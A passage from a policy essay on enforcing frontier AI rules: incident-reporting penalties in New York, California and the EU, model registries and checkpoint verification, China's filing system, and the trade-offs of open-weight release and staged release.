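Penalties for failing to report an incident are currently low in New York and California. New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gives victims no right to sue under the Act. Kodama and Chen report that California's limit is $1 million per violation.

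Operating in New York without a current disclosure statement costs a large developer 1,000 dollars a day, or 365,000 dollars a year. Even for a company with 500 million dollars in revenue, the threshold for this duty, the annual total is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue.

Smaller developers face even less risk of a penalty. A developer with little revenue must still report incidents if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the penalty clauses in both states mention only large developers.

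The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the limit is 600 million euros. McKernon and colleagues also favour fines based on turnover, and they are right, because a fixed fine that would ruin a start-up would barely affect Google.

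The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how readily it will use them. Under the *Code of Practice*, the company is supposed to act first. It must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary if the risks are no longer acceptable by its own criteria, or soon won't be.

In China, where fines are small, the main penalty is losing access to the market. The 2022 rules give officials no express power to cancel a model's filing if the model turns out to be dangerous, so they would probably order a takedown and deal with the registry entry later.

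The registry should keep a withdrawn model's entry and add the date and reason for the withdrawal, because the model's test results help officials judge its successors. The model's weights may also still be worth stealing. The Code generally requires a company to protect them until it has securely deleted or published them, so the entry should also record whether the company has deleted them.

### Using only registered models

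McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to check that a model is registered before they use it, with fines as a secondary tool. A bank that wanted to build a customer-service tool on Heron 2 would first look up the model's entry. If the authority had suspended the entry, the bank would have to choose another model, and Lowmoor would lose a customer without a court case. This threat is far stronger than a fine of 1,000 dollars a day, because it grows with the developer's sales.

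In China, an app's operator must name the filed model it uses, so officials who become worried about a model can find the registered apps that depend on it. But the app's entry doesn't identify a checkpoint, so the operator can't tell whether the developer has quietly replaced the version that officials tested.

A rule limited to registered models would have to cover versions. A customer can't compute the hash of weights that stay on the developer's servers, so the developer should have to state which checkpoint it is running and face a heavy fine for lying. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check the hash. But any fine-tuning changes the hash, so a strict rule would treat every adapted copy as an unregistered model. The authority could accept an adapted copy if its user records the original model and the kind of change, and repeats any tests the change requires.

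Suspending a popular model could immediately break thousands of products that depend on it. Except in emergencies, customers should have a few weeks to switch to another model. A suspension also affects only people who obey it, so it won't stop a criminal who has already downloaded a copy.

### Open weights

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can delete the download page, but it can't switch off existing copies or see what their users do. It may learn about an attack only from the news. The *Code of Practice* suggests watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, which is sensible but will miss anyone who works in private. An expiry date on the test result is also much less useful, because the developer can't withdraw the model if a retest in the second year goes badly.

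The checks must therefore come before publication. The authority should also leave a wider safety margin than it would for a hosted service, because its decision has to hold for as long as copies exist. Attackers with a downloaded copy would have years to find improvements like the note-keeping method that nearly tripled Heron 2's success rate.

Defenders of open weights reply that publication makes people safer in other ways. Anyone can repeat the developer's tests on a published model and inspect it for hidden flaws without asking permission. Open models also help with defence. A hospital, for example, can use one to search for weaknesses in its own network without revealing them to a foreign company. No government can switch off the hospital's copy, whereas US export controls cut off public access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

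Outside evaluators don't always need published weights to inspect a model, though. The *Code of Practice* lets a company give them access in several ways, including publishing the weights. Evaluators should normally get the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, and the company usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Published weights are harder to replace for defensive use. A large electricity company could negotiate a private copy of a closed model, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably couldn't.

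Defenders can also argue that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. This is often true, and the Code partly reflects it by exempting companies from their security commitments for any model less capable than one already open to download. But the argument can't justify publishing the first open model to cross a danger threshold. The laws in California and New York also limit it, because their definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information the public can already get in much the same form only if the source isn't another foundation model.

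Staged release is a reasonable middle course. The Code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users, widening it gradually as monitoring results come in, and holding back the weights at first. A developer might offer a model with strong hacking skills to security teams for three months, then to the public as a hosted service for another three, before applying to publish the weights. This would give software companies six months to fix the flaws the model can find, which is roughly the lead AISI found closed models to have over open ones on cyber tasks.

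Some small laboratories can't afford to host a large model for months, so a state laboratory or a cloud company might have to do it for them. Monitoring a hosted service also reveals little about what people could do with an unfiltered copy. The developer should therefore have to submit results from new tests of fine-tuned versions before it publishes the weights, and the authority should be free to refuse publication even if the hosted service has caused no trouble.
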